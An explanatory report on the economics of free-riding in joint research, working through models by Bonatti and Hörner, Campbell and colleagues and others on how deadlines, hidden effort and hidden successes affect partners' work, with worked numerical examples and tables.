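# Deadlines as a remedy for free-riding in joint research

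## Why partners in a joint search wait for each other

In joint research, several people or organisations work towards a result that will benefit all of them. Two laboratories may look for the same vaccine and agree to share whatever either of them finds, or a group of co-authors may try to prove a theorem that will carry all their names. These arrangements spread the cost of a search, but they also weaken each member's reason to search. Anyone who gains from a discovery no matter who makes it has some reason to leave the work to the others. Economists call this free-riding and study it as moral hazard in teams, where moral hazard means the temptation to do less than one's share when nobody can check.

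In a search that lasts months or years, partners free-ride mostly by delaying. A partner who is willing to work may still put off starting until next month, in case somebody else has found the answer by then. If everyone reasons this way, a result that all of them want arrives late, or perhaps not at all.

A deadline is one remedy economists have proposed. The partners agree at the outset to end the project on a fixed date, which leaves them less time to put work off. But a deadline that makes them work sooner also prevents later work that would have been worth doing, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. Judging that requires knowing why partners wait and how much they lose by waiting.

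### Two partners and a project that may be impossible

Much of this literature starts from the model in Bonatti and Hörner's *Collaborating* (2011). In its simplest form, two partners each choose an effort between 0 (idle) and 1 (full time) at every moment, and each bears a private cost of c per unit of effort. If the project is feasible, an effort of u produces a breakthrough at rate λu, so the chance of success over a short time dt is λu·dt. The two partners' rates add up. The first breakthrough, whoever makes it, ends the project and gives each partner a prize worth v. One partner's prize takes nothing away from the other's, as with a proof that both can then use. Both partners discount future costs and prizes at rate r.

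Neither partner sees how hard the other is working, but both learn immediately when either succeeds. In their survey of the field, *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) suggest picturing collaborators in different places who share an online folder, where any solution appears as soon as someone has it. The folder doesn't show how much time each person spent working.

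The partners also do not know whether the project can succeed at all. They begin with a common belief p, the probability they give to its being feasible, and they revise it as the work goes on. Suppose that between them they have put in a total effort of X and nothing has come of it. A feasible project gets through that much work without a breakthrough with probability e^(−λX), and an infeasible one does so for certain. Bayes' rule then turns the starting belief p₀ into

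p = p₀e^(−λX) / (p₀e^(−λX) + 1 − p₀).

The calculation is easier with odds, because fruitless work X multiplies p/(1 − p) by e^(−λX). If the odds are even at the start and λ is 1 per year, one person-year of fruitless work lowers the belief from 0.5 to about 0.27. A year in which nobody works leaves the belief unchanged, although each partner has to estimate how much work the other has done.

That last detail has an odd consequence. A partner who secretly slacks knows that less work has gone into the project than the other supposes, and so finds the lack of success less discouraging. The other notices nothing and carries on as planned. If the slacking were visible, the other would stay more optimistic too and would work harder later on, which is just what a slacker would like. Slacking therefore pays better in the open. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that hidden effort leads to more work than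 observed effort in the symmetric equilibrium of this model. (An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each partner, that none of them gains by changing alone. It is symmetric when all the plans are the same.)

### Earlier models of shared learning

Economists studied shared learning before they added a shared prize. Their standard model was the two-armed bandit, a choice between a slot machine with a known payout and a risky one that may be better or may be worthless. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) gave several people copies of the same risky machine and let each of them watch the others play. Each person's trials inform everybody, so each is tempted to let others do the experimenting. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing incentive, which they called the encouragement effect. If my trials today may bring other people back to the risky machine tomorrow, I have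 an extra reason to make them, because I will learn from theirs.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, simplified the machine so that a good one pays out at random moments and a bad one never does. They showed that free-riding leads to too little experimentation in every equilibrium in which people's behaviour depends only on their common belief. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain that the encouragement effect disappears here because a trial without a payout can only make the others more pessimistic. In the symmetric equilibrium, a group of any size gives up at the same belief as a single person would, but takes longer to reach it. The members are still better off than they would be alone, since they divide the cost of the trials. They can do even better by taking turns, though that is harder to arrange when they can't see whether the others are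 taking theirs.

In the bandit models, players wait so they can learn from each other's results, but a payout goes only to the person who pulled the lever. In a joint project, each partner has a second reason to wait, because the other's work may also win them the prize.

### The comparison that fixes how hard partners work

A single comparison shows how much effort to expect when there is no deadline. Guo and Roesler (2016) make this comparison for two partners in *Private Learning and Exit Decisions in Collaboration*. Their model is richer than Bonatti and Hörner's and reduces to it when an infeasible project can never succeed, partners receive no private bad news, and they have no better option elsewhere.

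A partner might consider moving a little effort from today to tomorrow, where "today" and "tomorrow" are short intervals of equal length. Total effort by the end of tomorrow will be the same either way, so the belief and everything that follows will be the same too. The partner therefore needs to compare only these two days.

A partner can gain by waiting because the other may succeed today, making tomorrow's extra effort unnecessary and saving its cost. If the other partner works at effort u, success comes at rate pλu, so each unit of effort put off saves pλu·c in expectation.

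Impatience gives partners a reason not to wait. A unit of effort costs c and brings a chance pλ of winning the prize v, for a net gain of pλv − c. Delaying the effort delays that gain, a loss of r(pλv − c).

The partner's own chance of success also enters the calculation, but it cancels out because two possible savings are the same size. Extra effort today might make the work already planned for tomorrow unnecessary. If that effort is postponed instead, the work already planned for today might make it unnecessary.

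Now suppose the other partner were working very hard. The saving from waiting would exceed the cost of delay, and the sensible thing would be to wait. If the other partner were doing nothing, there would be nothing to wait for, and the sensible thing would be to start. In a symmetric equilibrium with effort somewhere between these extremes, the two sides have to balance:

pλu·c = r(pλv − c).

With n partners there are n − 1 others whose success would save the cost, so (n − 1)u takes the place of u on the left. Solving for u gives the effort of each partner:

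u = (r/λ)(λv/c − 1/p)/(n − 1).

The formula applies when its result is between 0 and 1. If the result is above 1, every partner works full time, because waiting is not worthwhile even when all the others are working full time.

Effort rises with the belief p and with the size of the prize relative to the cost. It reaches zero at p = c/(λv), where the expected return on a unit of effort equals its cost. Effort also rises with the discount rate. Partners who hardly discount the future lose little by waiting, so they do little work.

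Procrastination here means putting off effort in the hope that a partner succeeds first, and even people with perfect self-control would do it. A researcher with the same discount rate but no partner has nobody to wait for, so they work full time from the first day until their belief that the project can succeed has fallen to c/(λv), and then stop.

This sets it apart from the better-known idea that people use deadlines to discipline themselves. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch argued for such personal deadlines in *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002). The journal retracted that paper in September 2026 after analysts found evidence of data tampering, as Retraction Watch reported in *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin's *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) had already found that changing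 the deadlines made a negligible difference to performance.

### A running example

This example has two partners (n = 2), with λ = 1, v = 1, c = 0.2, r = 0.1 and a starting belief of p = 0.5. With time measured in years, one person working full time on a feasible project would need a year on average, a year of full-time work costs a fifth of the prize, and partners discount the future at 10 per cent a year. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the formulas above.

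At the start, each partner works at an effort of 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3, or a day and a half in a five-day week. At that level, putting off a unit of effort saves 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03 in expected cost, which equals the loss from delaying the net gain, 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.03. If the other partner were working full time, the saving would be 0.1, more than three times the loss from delay. So two partners cannot both be expected to work full time, even though both would be better off if they did.

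As the work brings no success, the belief falls and effort falls with it:

| Years without a breakthrough | Belief that the project is feasible | Effort of each partner | Chance, seen from the start, of success by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 37% |

After five years, each partner works about one week a year, but effort never quite stops. The belief is falling toward 0.2, the point at which work is no longer worthwhile, but it falls only when the partners work, and they work less as it gets closer. The odds are 0.25 + 0.75e^(−0.8t), which approaches 0.25 (a belief of 0.2) without reaching it. Bonatti and Hörner describe the same general pattern, in which collaboration dwindles but does not cease while the project remains unsolved.

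If no breakthrough comes, the two partners together do 1.39 person-years of work over all time. A researcher working alone would do the same amount in 1.39 years and then give up. Adding the second partner doesn't increase the total, as in the model of Keller and colleagues, and it slows the work considerably.

Adding more partners makes this worse. Each partner has more people to wait for, and effort per person falls faster than the number of partners rises. Total effort is proportional to n/(n − 1), where n is the number of partners, so in the example it starts at 0.6 with two partners, 0.45 with three and 0.33 with ten. The eventual chance of success is 37.5 per cent in every case, because the belief always approaches 0.2, but larger groups take longer to succeed. When a breakthrough does come, it takes 1.25 years on average with two partners, 1.67 with three and 2.25 with ten, against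 0.54 for someone alone. Even with the delay, each partner's expected payoff, after costs and discounting, is higher in a group, at 0.24 with two partners and 0.26 with three, against 0.16 alone, because a larger group divides the costs among more people.

These comparisons assume that a newcomer does not reduce anyone else's prize. If three partners had to split the pair's total of 2, each one's prize would be only 0.67. Their combined effort would start at 0.2 instead of 0.45, and they would no longer find effort worthwhile at a belief of 0.3.

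The joint optimum is the plan one person would choose for all the partners to maximize their total payoff. A unit of effort costs c but brings a chance of n prizes, so it is worth making as long as nλvp exceeds c. Because the plan counts everyone's costs together, nobody gains by leaving work to somebody else, and there is no reason to go slowly. In the example, both partners should work full time until the belief has fallen to 0.1, which takes 1.10 years and 2.20 person-years of work, and then give up for good. A feasible project would succeed with a probability of 89 per cent instead of 75, and the average wait for a breakthrough would be 0.36 years instead of 1.25.

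Each partner's expected payoff is 0.28 under the joint optimum and 0.24 when they free-ride, a loss of about a seventh. Roughly half of the loss comes from slowness, since the payoff would be 0.26 if the partners did the same amount of work as in equilibrium but at full speed. The other half comes from work they never do. The exact split depends on the numbers chosen, but the distinction matters because a deadline can make partners work faster, though it cannot by itself make them carry on for longer.

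Greater patience does not help the partners either. If the discount rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05, they work half as hard at any given belief, and a breakthrough takes twice as long on average. Each partner's expected payoff stays the same because the longer delay cancels out the benefit of discounting the future less.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The formula is simple partly because the model assumes that cost is proportional to effort, that the partners are identical, and that every fruitless hour makes the next one look less promising. Külpmann's *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (2025) relaxes the last assumption by treating a project as needing an unknown total amount of effort, which can follow almost any distribution. Bonatti and Hörner's model corresponds to an exponential distribution with some chance that no amount of effort will ever be enough.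 In other projects, past work brings the goal nearer and makes the next hour more likely to succeed. Partners then have a reason to work early, because this encourages everyone later, and effort need not dwindle. Külpmann also assumes that costs rise more than proportionally with effort, so the distribution is not the only difference between the two models. Even so, the partners' total effort up to any date never exceeds what would be best for the group. The prediction that partners work too little therefore seems to depend less on the exact assumptions than the prediction that their effort gradually declines.

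In Guo and Roesler's model, partners can leave for an alternative and may privately discover that the project is bad. A partner who discovers this may not say so. Leaving would reveal the news to the other partner, whereas staying requires little sacrifice and preserves the chance that the other's effort will succeed by luck. Partners can therefore waste time by concealing bad news as well as by putting off work. Guo and Roesler find that an attractive alternative reduces both problems, because a partner who stays without working is then giving something up. If the alternative is good enough, the partners behave just as they would under the joint optimum.

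### Four views of what a deadline does

A deadline also affects the choice between working now and waiting. Waiting is attractive because the work can be done later, and a fixed end date eventually removes that option. Economists disagree about when a deadline does more good than harm, mainly because they disagree about what the underlying problem is.

Bonatti and Hörner argue that deadlines help when nobody knows whether the project can succeed, but that better monitoring may not. In the running example, a near enough deadline would make both partners work full time from the start, but it would also end the search while it might still be worth continuing.

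Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, also favour a deadline, but for partners who know that success is possible and can hide it. Concealment keeps the others working as the deadline approaches. There is some reason to think that concealment could reduce waiting even without a deadline. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, study a two-person bandit problem in which each player can see what the other tries but not the results. In the equilibria where neither player randomises, the two experiment between one and two times as much as would be best for them jointly.

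Another view is that the date of the deadline matters less than what partners learn before it and what kind of project they have taken on. Külpmann's results suggest this, and he cites work by Georgiadis (2017) in which occasional progress checks can lead partners to the joint optimum.

The remaining view is a worry about where partners direct their effort. In all the models above, partners choose how hard to work, but hardly ever what to work on. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) treats these as separate incentive problems and finds that they call for opposite contracts, with rewards coming late to keep someone working and early to steer how they explore new approaches. The paper concerns one researcher under contract, not a partnership. But if a similar divide exists in joint research, a deadline could get partners to work sooner while pushing them towards safe and shallow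 questions, and this would count as a success in a model where effort is the only choice.

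## The view that a deadline helps when nobody knows whether the project can succeed

A partner who skips a day's work usually expects to do it later, but work skipped near a fixed end date never gets done. This is the core of Bonatti and Hörner's case for deadlines in *Collaborating*.

A deadline is also practical for partners who cannot see each other's effort. They cannot base payments or punishments on hours worked, but they can all verify the date. A deadline should also help them learn sooner whether the project deserves more of their time. Their belief that it can succeed falls only when they work without success, so partners who work slowly can spend years unsure about a project that is impossible. These benefits depend on the partners actually stopping at the deadline, which they may not want to do when it arrives.

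### How near the deadline has to be

The figures in this section are this report's own calculations. They use the running example (λ = 1, v = 1, c = 0.2, r = 0.1 and a starting belief of 0.5), except that a breakthrough after a date T is worth nothing to anyone.

Suppose both partners plan to work full time until the deadline. A partner who skips some work on the first day cannot make it up later, because every later day is already full.

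A unit of effort costs c and brings a breakthrough at rate pλ. To the partner who makes it, though, the breakthrough is worth less than the whole prize, because without it the search would go on and might win the prize anyway. Let w be what a partner can expect from the rest of the search if the project is feasible. (A breakthrough can come only if the project is feasible, so the other case doesn't matter here.) A breakthrough now improves the partner's position by v − w, and the effort is worth making if

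pλ(v − w) ≥ c.

In the example this becomes 0.5 × (1 − w) ≥ 0.2, so partners are willing to work full time only if w, the value to them of the rest of the search, is at most 0.6.

When n partners work full time and have time T left,

w = (nλv − c)/(r + nλ) × (1 − e^(−(r + nλ)T)).

The fraction is the value of a full-time search with no end date, which is 1.8/2.1 = 0.857 in the example. This exceeds 0.6, so without a deadline each partner would rather leave the work to the other. The second factor is the share of this value that remains when the search has to stop at T. The product falls to 0.6 when T is shortened to 0.573 years, or about seven months. This is the full-effort deadline, the longest one under which both partners work as hard as they can from the start.

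The partners must also stay willing to work until the deadline. As their work fails, they lose hope, which weakens their reason to continue, but w also falls as the deadline approaches, which strengthens it. In the example, the fall in w outweighs the loss of hope throughout. On the last day, w is zero and the partners' belief that the project can succeed is 0.24, so a unit of effort has an expected return of 0.24, which is still more than its cost of 0.2.

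A partner who secretly takes a week off does not then want to take a second one, because that partner is now the more hopeful of the two and so keener to get back to work. Hörner and Skrzypacz point out that secret slacking corrects itself in this way whenever only good news can arrive.

### What the partners gain, and why it is so little

The full-effort deadline speeds up the research considerably. Partners who face it have a 34 per cent chance of a breakthrough by that date. Partners with no deadline have a 14 per cent chance by the same date and need three years to reach 34 per cent. Breakthroughs made before the deadline take 0.23 years on average, compared with 1.25 years for partners with no deadline.

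The best available deadline barely raises the project's value to the partners. Each partner's expected payoff is 0.244 with the deadline and 0.241 without it. The joint optimum gives 0.282, so the deadline closes about a thirteenth of the gap.

The reason is that the partners work faster only by giving up the chance of a late success. Doing the 1.39 person-years of the no-deadline case at full speed would be worth about 0.020 more to each of them, but they will not work at full speed if the deadline leaves time for that much work. They have to stop after 1.15 person-years, and losing the rest reduces the gain by 0.017. The lost work would have been worth doing, since at a belief of 0.24 another unit of effort would bring the pair 0.48 in expected prizes for a cost of 0.2.

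The result is this close for a reason more general than the choice of numbers. Without a deadline, the partners start out working part time, which they do only because they are indifferent between working a little more and a little less. That indifference means pλ(v − w) = c, so w is again 0.6. If the project is feasible, then, the partners do equally well with the full-effort deadline and without it, and the early successes exactly make up for the missing late ones.

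All of the gain comes from projects that turn out to be impossible. On these, the deadline limits each partner to 0.57 years of wasted work, instead of 0.69 years spread over a much longer period. After discounting, the wasted work lowers each partner's payoff by 0.111 instead of 0.118. Since the project has a one-half chance of being impossible, the deadline raises each partner's expected payoff by 0.003.

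Other starting assumptions give similar results. If the partners begin with a belief of 0.9 that the project can succeed, the full-effort deadline lengthens to 1.13 years and raises the payoff from 0.672 to 0.679. Three partners who begin at 0.5 need a deadline of 0.35 years, and each gains less than 0.003. So a deadline does help in this model, but it raises the payoff by only around 1 per cent.

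People outside the partnership might value speed more than the partners do, in which case a deadline suits them. An outsider who will benefit from the discovery bears none of the cost of the search. If they discount the future at 10 per cent a year, as the partners do, the deadline makes no difference to them, for the same reason that it makes none to the partners when the project is feasible. If they discount at 30 per cent, the deadline makes the prospect of a breakthrough worth 17 per cent more to them. At 5 per cent, it makes the prospect worth about 4 per cent less.

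### A deadline that is too early or too late

If the deadline falls after the full-effort date, the partners begin as they would without one, working part time and gradually slowing down. Once the deadline is close enough to make full-time work worthwhile, they work full time until it arrives. A later deadline makes the part-time phase longer and the full-time phase shorter.

| Deadline | How the partners work | Chance of success | Expected payoff of each partner |
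|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Full time throughout | 31.6% | 0.230 |
| About 7 months (0.573 years) | Full time throughout | 34.1% | 0.244 |
| 1 year | Part time for 6½ months, then full time | 35.2% | 0.243 |
| 2 years | Part time for 21 months, then full time | 36.6% | 0.242 |
| None | Part time, dwindling | 37.5% | 0.241 |
| Joint optimum, for comparison | Full time for 13 months | 44.4% | 0.282 |

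Setting the deadline a month before the best date lowers each partner's payoff by 0.017, roughly forty times the loss of about 0.0004 from setting it a month after. A deadline only a week too early leaves the partners slightly worse off than having none. If partners are already working full time, a shorter deadline doesn't speed them up, and it removes days of worthwhile search.

This matters because the best deadline depends on things the partners can only guess. It is under three months away if they initially put the chance that the project can succeed at 0.3, and nearly fourteen months away if they put it at 0.9. Someone who has to set a deadline without knowing how promising the project is should probably lean towards a late one and not expect it to help much.

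### Whether a deadline can reach the joint optimum

Georgiadis (2017), in *Deadlines and infrequent monitoring in the dynamic provision of public goods*, describes the result in much stronger terms. He writes in his review of earlier work that *Collaborating* shows that partners can reach the joint optimum if they choose the deadline well, but the running example contradicts this claim.

Under the joint optimum, both partners work full time for 1.10 years. At the start, w would be 0.77, and a unit of effort would improve a partner's prospects by only 0.5 × (1 − 0.77), or about 0.11, which is less than its cost of 0.2, so each would rather let the other begin. If they set a deadline at 1.10 years, they would work part time for the first months, as in the one-year case in the table.

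Whatever the numbers, a deadline also cannot keep the partners searching for as long as the joint optimum requires. The joint optimum always has them continue past the point where a partner who counts only their own prize would stop (in the example, down to a belief of 0.1 instead of 0.2). Past that point, a partner's expected return is smaller than their own cost, so they won't work even on the last day, when there is nothing left to wait for.

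Georgiadis may have had another version of the model or a narrower standard of comparison in mind, but his summary is too strong for the model as Hörner and Skrzypacz describe it. Bonatti and Hörner claim only that deadlines help mitigate the problem.

### Why watching each other work may not help

Bonatti and Hörner find that making effort visible does not necessarily help partners who suspect each other of slacking, because a partner gains more from slacking when the others can see it.

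Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, shows how large the effect can be in a two-stage version of the model. Two partners each choose an effort between 0 and 100 per cent, and choose once more if they have no breakthrough. The project is feasible with probability one half. In each stage, a feasible project succeeds with a probability equal to the average of the two efforts. A breakthrough gives both partners €13. An effort of e costs 2e² euros, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.

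The second stage is the last, so nobody has a reason to wait. An extra unit of effort returns 13p/2 and has a marginal cost of 4e, so each partner chooses an effort of 1.625p, working harder the more hopeful they still are.

If effort is hidden, each partner puts in 34 per cent in the first stage. If that fails, their belief that the project can succeed drops to 0.40, and they put in 65 per cent in the second. If one partner does nothing in the first stage and the other cannot see this, the other's belief and second-stage effort are the same as before. If the other can see it, they realise that the project has been tested less, so their belief drops only to 0.45 and they put in 74 per cent. The idle partner therefore gets nine percentage points more effort from the other when the idleness is visible. Both partners anticipate this, so when each can see what the other does, first-stage effort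 falls to 10 per cent in equilibrium. The best plan for the pair would be to put in 100 per cent at once.

When Brütt ran the game with students in Amsterdam, they worked much harder in the first stage than predicted, putting in 61 per cent when effort was hidden and 71 per cent when it was visible. Visibility seems to have encouraged them, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.058), though it was a little clearer in the second half of the session.

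The students did understand the point about beliefs. Those who saw a partner work hard without success became more pessimistic, and pessimistic students did less in the second stage. Students also expected their partners to react in the same way. They still worked hard in the first stage, and Brütt's preferred explanation is that people use visible effort to lead by example and set a norm of working hard. The mechanism in Bonatti and Hörner's argument therefore appears to be real, but it was outweighed in this experiment. The students also changed partners every round, so colleagues who work together for years might care even more about setting an example. These results count more against the claim that monitoring does harm than against the weaker claim that it need not help.

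### When the news that may arrive is bad

The argument about monitoring depends on a lack of news being discouraging. In some joint searches it is reassuring, because any news would be bad. Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, study this case, with new drugs, medical devices and hydraulic fracturing among their examples. Each player decides when to start using a technology that promises savings but may be dangerous. If it is dangerous, using it causes breakdowns at random times, and everyone hears about them. The longer people use it without a breakdown, the safer it looks.

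The players here share no prize and gain from each other only by learning, so each would like someone else to go first. But when a player visibly holds back, fewer people have tested the technology, so the others become less confident and hold back too, leaving the first player with less help. Bonatti and Hörner prove that the players experiment more, and have lower expected costs, when they can see each other's choices.

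Hidden choices cause another problem. A player who expects the other to start soon does best to wait and learn from their experience, but one who expects the other to start very late should start right away, because waiting would waste too much time. With two players and a starting belief that makes this a real choice, at least one player would want to deviate from any pair of fixed starting dates. In equilibrium each therefore picks a date partly at random, and they cannot coordinate. Their beliefs also diverge as time passes without a breakdown, because a player who started early knows of more trouble-free use than one who is still waiting. Adding more players doesn't change each one's expected cost, whereas players who can see each other do benefit from a larger group.

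Bonatti and Hörner also compare this with the bandit model of Keller and colleagues, in which the only news is good. If the players in that model cannot see each other's choices, the delay disappears, and they all experiment at full speed until they reach the belief at which a person working alone would stop.

So partners considering monitoring each other should ask what they would conclude from hearing nothing. The case for a deadline also does not extend easily to projects where the news that arrives is bad. A safe technology yields its benefits over years of use, and most of them would be lost if a deadline stopped them early.

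### When news of a success arrives late

In *Collaborating*, everyone learns of a breakthrough the moment it happens. Gordon, Marlats and Ménager (2021), in *Observation delays in teams and effort cycles*, suppose instead that partners hear of each other's successes only after a fixed delay, as they might if laboratories reported every few months. In equilibrium, the partners then alternate between working as hard as they can and not working at all, instead of working steadily part-time.

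An example in which news takes three months to arrive shows roughly why. If your partner was working hard three months ago, news of a success could arrive any day and make your own effort pointless, so you have a reason to wait. You gain nothing by waiting if your partner was resting then, because no news can be due now. Each partner therefore tends to rest when news from the other's busy period could arrive, and to work otherwise. When news travels faster, the rests become shorter and more frequent.

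Gordon and colleagues also find that a small delay makes patient partners work harder on average and finish sooner. Like the result on hidden effort, this suggests that partners can know too much about one another. In both cases the information gives them something to wait for or a way to influence each other by holding back.

Others have proposed using such a delay on purpose. Georgiadis cites work by Bimpikis and Drakopoulos (2014) in which partners can reach the joint optimum in a related experimentation problem by agreeing to share nothing until a certain date and then share everything. Hörner and Skrzypacz mention a similar proposal for a blackout period, which is the best policy within a certain class, and add that nobody yet knows the best way to manage information in general. Under either scheme, partners would still need to set a date in advance, but on that date they would share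 their findings, and they could continue the search afterwards.

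## The view that a deadline helps when partners can hide their successes

A blackout period works only if the partners keep their promise to share nothing. In *Delay and Deadlines*, Campbell and colleagues study partners who made no such promise but stay quiet because each gains by hiding a success from the other. They find that a deadline can help these partners because they hide their successes.

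The model has two partners and a project that both know is feasible. At every moment, each partner chooses an effort level u, up to a maximum of m. Effort costs c per unit and brings that partner a success at rate λu. A success makes the project more valuable without ending it. The project is worth v₁ to each partner after one success, and a second success adds a smaller amount, v₂. For example, two engineers might be looking for ways to repair a machine, where one idea will probably be enough and a second is a useful backup.

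Either partner can carry out the project at any time, using whatever they have both found by then. Until one of them does, each loses δ per unit of time, which replaces discounting. At the deadline, they must carry out the project as it stands. Partners can prove that they have had a success but not that they haven't, so a partner who reports nothing may have found nothing or may be hiding a success.

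Campbell and colleagues assume that a first success is worth the effort to an individual partner but a second is not (λv₂ ≤ c). Each partner therefore stops working after having a success or learning of the other's. A second success may still be worth the effort to the pair as a whole, since both partners would benefit from it.

The example in this section uses λ = 1, m = 1, v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0.3, c = 0.4 and δ = 0.03, with time in years. One person working full time takes a year on average to produce a success. A year of full-time work costs 0.4, and a year of delay costs each partner 0.03. A second success costs 0.4 to produce and is worth only 0.3 to each partner, but 0.6 to the two together. A third would be worth nothing. The figures are this report's calculations, mostly from the paper's formulas.

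### When both partners hear of every success

If successes are public, both partners stop working and carry out the project as soon as one succeeds, so each has the usual reason to wait for the other.

Their effort again settles where the saving from putting off a unit of work equals the loss from delay. With the project known to be feasible, the saving is λu·c, and the loss is λδ because the partners may have to bear the delay cost for longer. Each therefore works at u = δ/c. In the example this is 0.075, or three hours in a forty-hour week, so the partners need 6.67 years on average for a first success, although either working full time would need only one year. Each partner's payoff is 0.60, barely more than the 0.57 that someone working alone would get.

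Here too, partners work full time once the deadline is close enough, which now means a remaining time of no more than Δ, where

e^(−2λmΔ) = (c − δ/m)/(2λv₁ − c − δ/m).

In the example Δ is 0.72 years, so a deadline of just under nine months makes both partners work full time from the start. They lose much less to delay, but the 24 per cent chance of ending up without a success exactly offsets that gain, so they are no better off.

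The reason is the same indifference as in Bonatti and Hörner's model. With any deadline of Δ or later, a success must improve a partner's position at the start by exactly c/λ. A public success is always worth v₁, so the payoff without one is v₁ − c/λ, or 0.60. A deadline before Δ gives the partners less, so a deadline never raises their payoff when successes are public. The small gain from a deadline in Bonatti and Hörner's model disappears because it came entirely from impossible projects.

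### Why a successful partner keeps quiet

*Time to Decide* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, deals mainly with committees and uses a two-period model to explain the motive for silence. In this model, a success is a piece of evidence about the right decision. The first member may already have some evidence, and can either call for a decision or wait another period at a cost of δ. The second member then decides how hard to look for evidence.

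Suppose the first member always called for a decision when they had evidence. If no call came, the second would conclude that the first had found nothing, and would search as hard as possible. But a first member who did have evidence would then do better to say nothing and let the second search. So when members lose little by waiting, there is no equilibrium in which the first member always speaks up.

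The members want the same outcome from the decision, and they share everything they know once someone calls for one. Before then, each hides evidence only because revealing it would discourage the other from looking for more.

Finding evidence discourages further search because each new piece usually adds less than the last. In the committee model, members estimate an unknown quantity and lose the square of their error. If their initial estimate has precision ε (the inverse of its variance) and each piece of evidence has precision τ, their expected loss with n pieces is 1/(ε + nτ), so the first piece reduces the loss by more than the second. The values of 1 and 0.3 in the example would arise if one piece of evidence were about 17 per cent more precise than the members' initial estimate.

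When time is continuous, a successful partner must keep deciding whether to disclose the success or wait. Let φ be the probability that the other partner has not yet succeeded. If the other partner works at effort u until succeeding, waiting brings an expected gain of λuφv₂ and a cost of δ per unit of time. At the start of the example, with the other partner working full time, the gain is 0.30 a year and the cost is 0.03. If the successful partner disclosed, the other would stop working and the gain would be lost.

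### Why hiding makes the partners work

Hidden successes affect the incentive to work in two opposing ways. They make a partner's own success more valuable, because the successful partner can stop working while the other continues. But they also make it more likely that the other has already succeeded, in which case the partner's own success would add only v₂. Campbell and colleagues prove that the first effect is larger, so hidden successes lead to more effort. In the example, with a deadline of 0.72 years, an immediate success improves a partner's position by 0.52 if successes are private and by 0.40 if they are public.

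The comparison between working today and working tomorrow makes the reason clearer. When successes are public, a partner who waits may hear news that makes the work unnecessary. When successful partners keep quiet until the deadline, there is no such news to wait for. There is also no hurry, since the project will run until the deadline anyway. Partners therefore do not care when they work, only whether the work is worth doing at all. It is worth doing if an extra success would repay its cost on the last day:

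λ[φv₁ + (1 − φ)v₂] ≥ c.

The two sides are equal when φ is (c/λ − v₂)/(v₁ − v₂), written φ̄, which is one-seventh in the example. If the probability that the other partner has succeeded by the deadline is above six-sevenths, a partner without a success would rather stop.

The first of two dates is X, the time in which full-time work lowers φ from 1 to φ̄, so that e^(−λmX) = φ̄. In the example, X is 1.95 years. With a deadline of X or earlier, both partners work full time until they succeed, hide their success, and carry out the project on the last day. X is therefore the full-effort deadline for partners who can hide successes, and it is more than two and a half times Δ, the full-effort deadline for partners who cannot.

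If the deadline is somewhat later than X, the partners cannot work full time throughout, because there would be so many successes that the last ones would not be worth the effort. They do the same total work as with a deadline of X, spread over the longer period. They have some freedom over when to do it, but must leave enough until late. If they did most of it early, a successful partner would soon be fairly sure that the other had succeeded too, and would see no point in waiting.

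The second date, Y, marks the longest time for which a successful partner is willing to keep quiet. It is the point at which the cost of waiting equals the expected value of the other's success, so

δY = (1 − φ̄)v₂.

In the example, Y is 8.57 years. With a deadline of Y, the partners might do nothing for the first 6.6 years and then work full time, or they might start at a tenth of full time and gradually increase to seven-tenths.

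While more than Y remains before the deadline, a partner who succeeds tells the other and carries out the project at once, because waiting is not worth it. During this time both partners work at the low effort δ/c, as they do when successes are public. If neither has succeeded when only Y remains, they start working harder on average and hiding any success.

All this assumes that successful partners lose little enough from delay to wait until the last day. In the example, δ has to be below 0.043. If δ is higher, Campbell and colleagues find a final phase in which successful partners carry out the project at random moments while unsuccessful ones work full time. Their conclusions about deadlines still hold in that case.

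### What a well-chosen deadline achieves

The best deadline is X. Extending the deadline up to X brings enough additional successes to justify the delay. Extending it from X to Y brings no additional work, so the wait only makes the partners worse off. Extending it beyond Y does not change their payoff.

| Deadline | Value of the project to each partner, hidden successes | Average time to completion, hidden successes | Payoff of each partner, hidden successes | Payoff of each partner, public successes |
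|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.5 years | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1 year | 0.98 | 1 year | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1.95 years (X) | 1.20 | 1.95 years | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 5 years | 1.20 | 5 years | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 8.57 years (Y) | 1.20 | 8.57 years | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 12 years | 1.12 | 7.8 years | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| None | 1.00 | 6.67 years | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Joint optimum, for comparison | 1.30 | 1 year | 0.87 | 0.87 |

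When partners can hide their successes, the best deadline in the example raises each partner's payoff by a third, from 0.60 to 0.80, and closes nearly three-quarters of the gap to the joint optimum. In the running example for Bonatti and Hörner's model, the gain was about 1 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two examples use different numbers, but the difference is real because only Bonatti and Hörner's partners still have something to wait for until the deadline is close.

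With a deadline, each partner does more work than without one, at an extra cost of 0.14, but saves the same amount in delay costs. The whole gain of 0.20 therefore comes from the second success, which the partners now often achieve. At the deadline, there is a 73 per cent chance that both have succeeded, a 24 per cent chance that only one has, and a 2 per cent chance that neither has.

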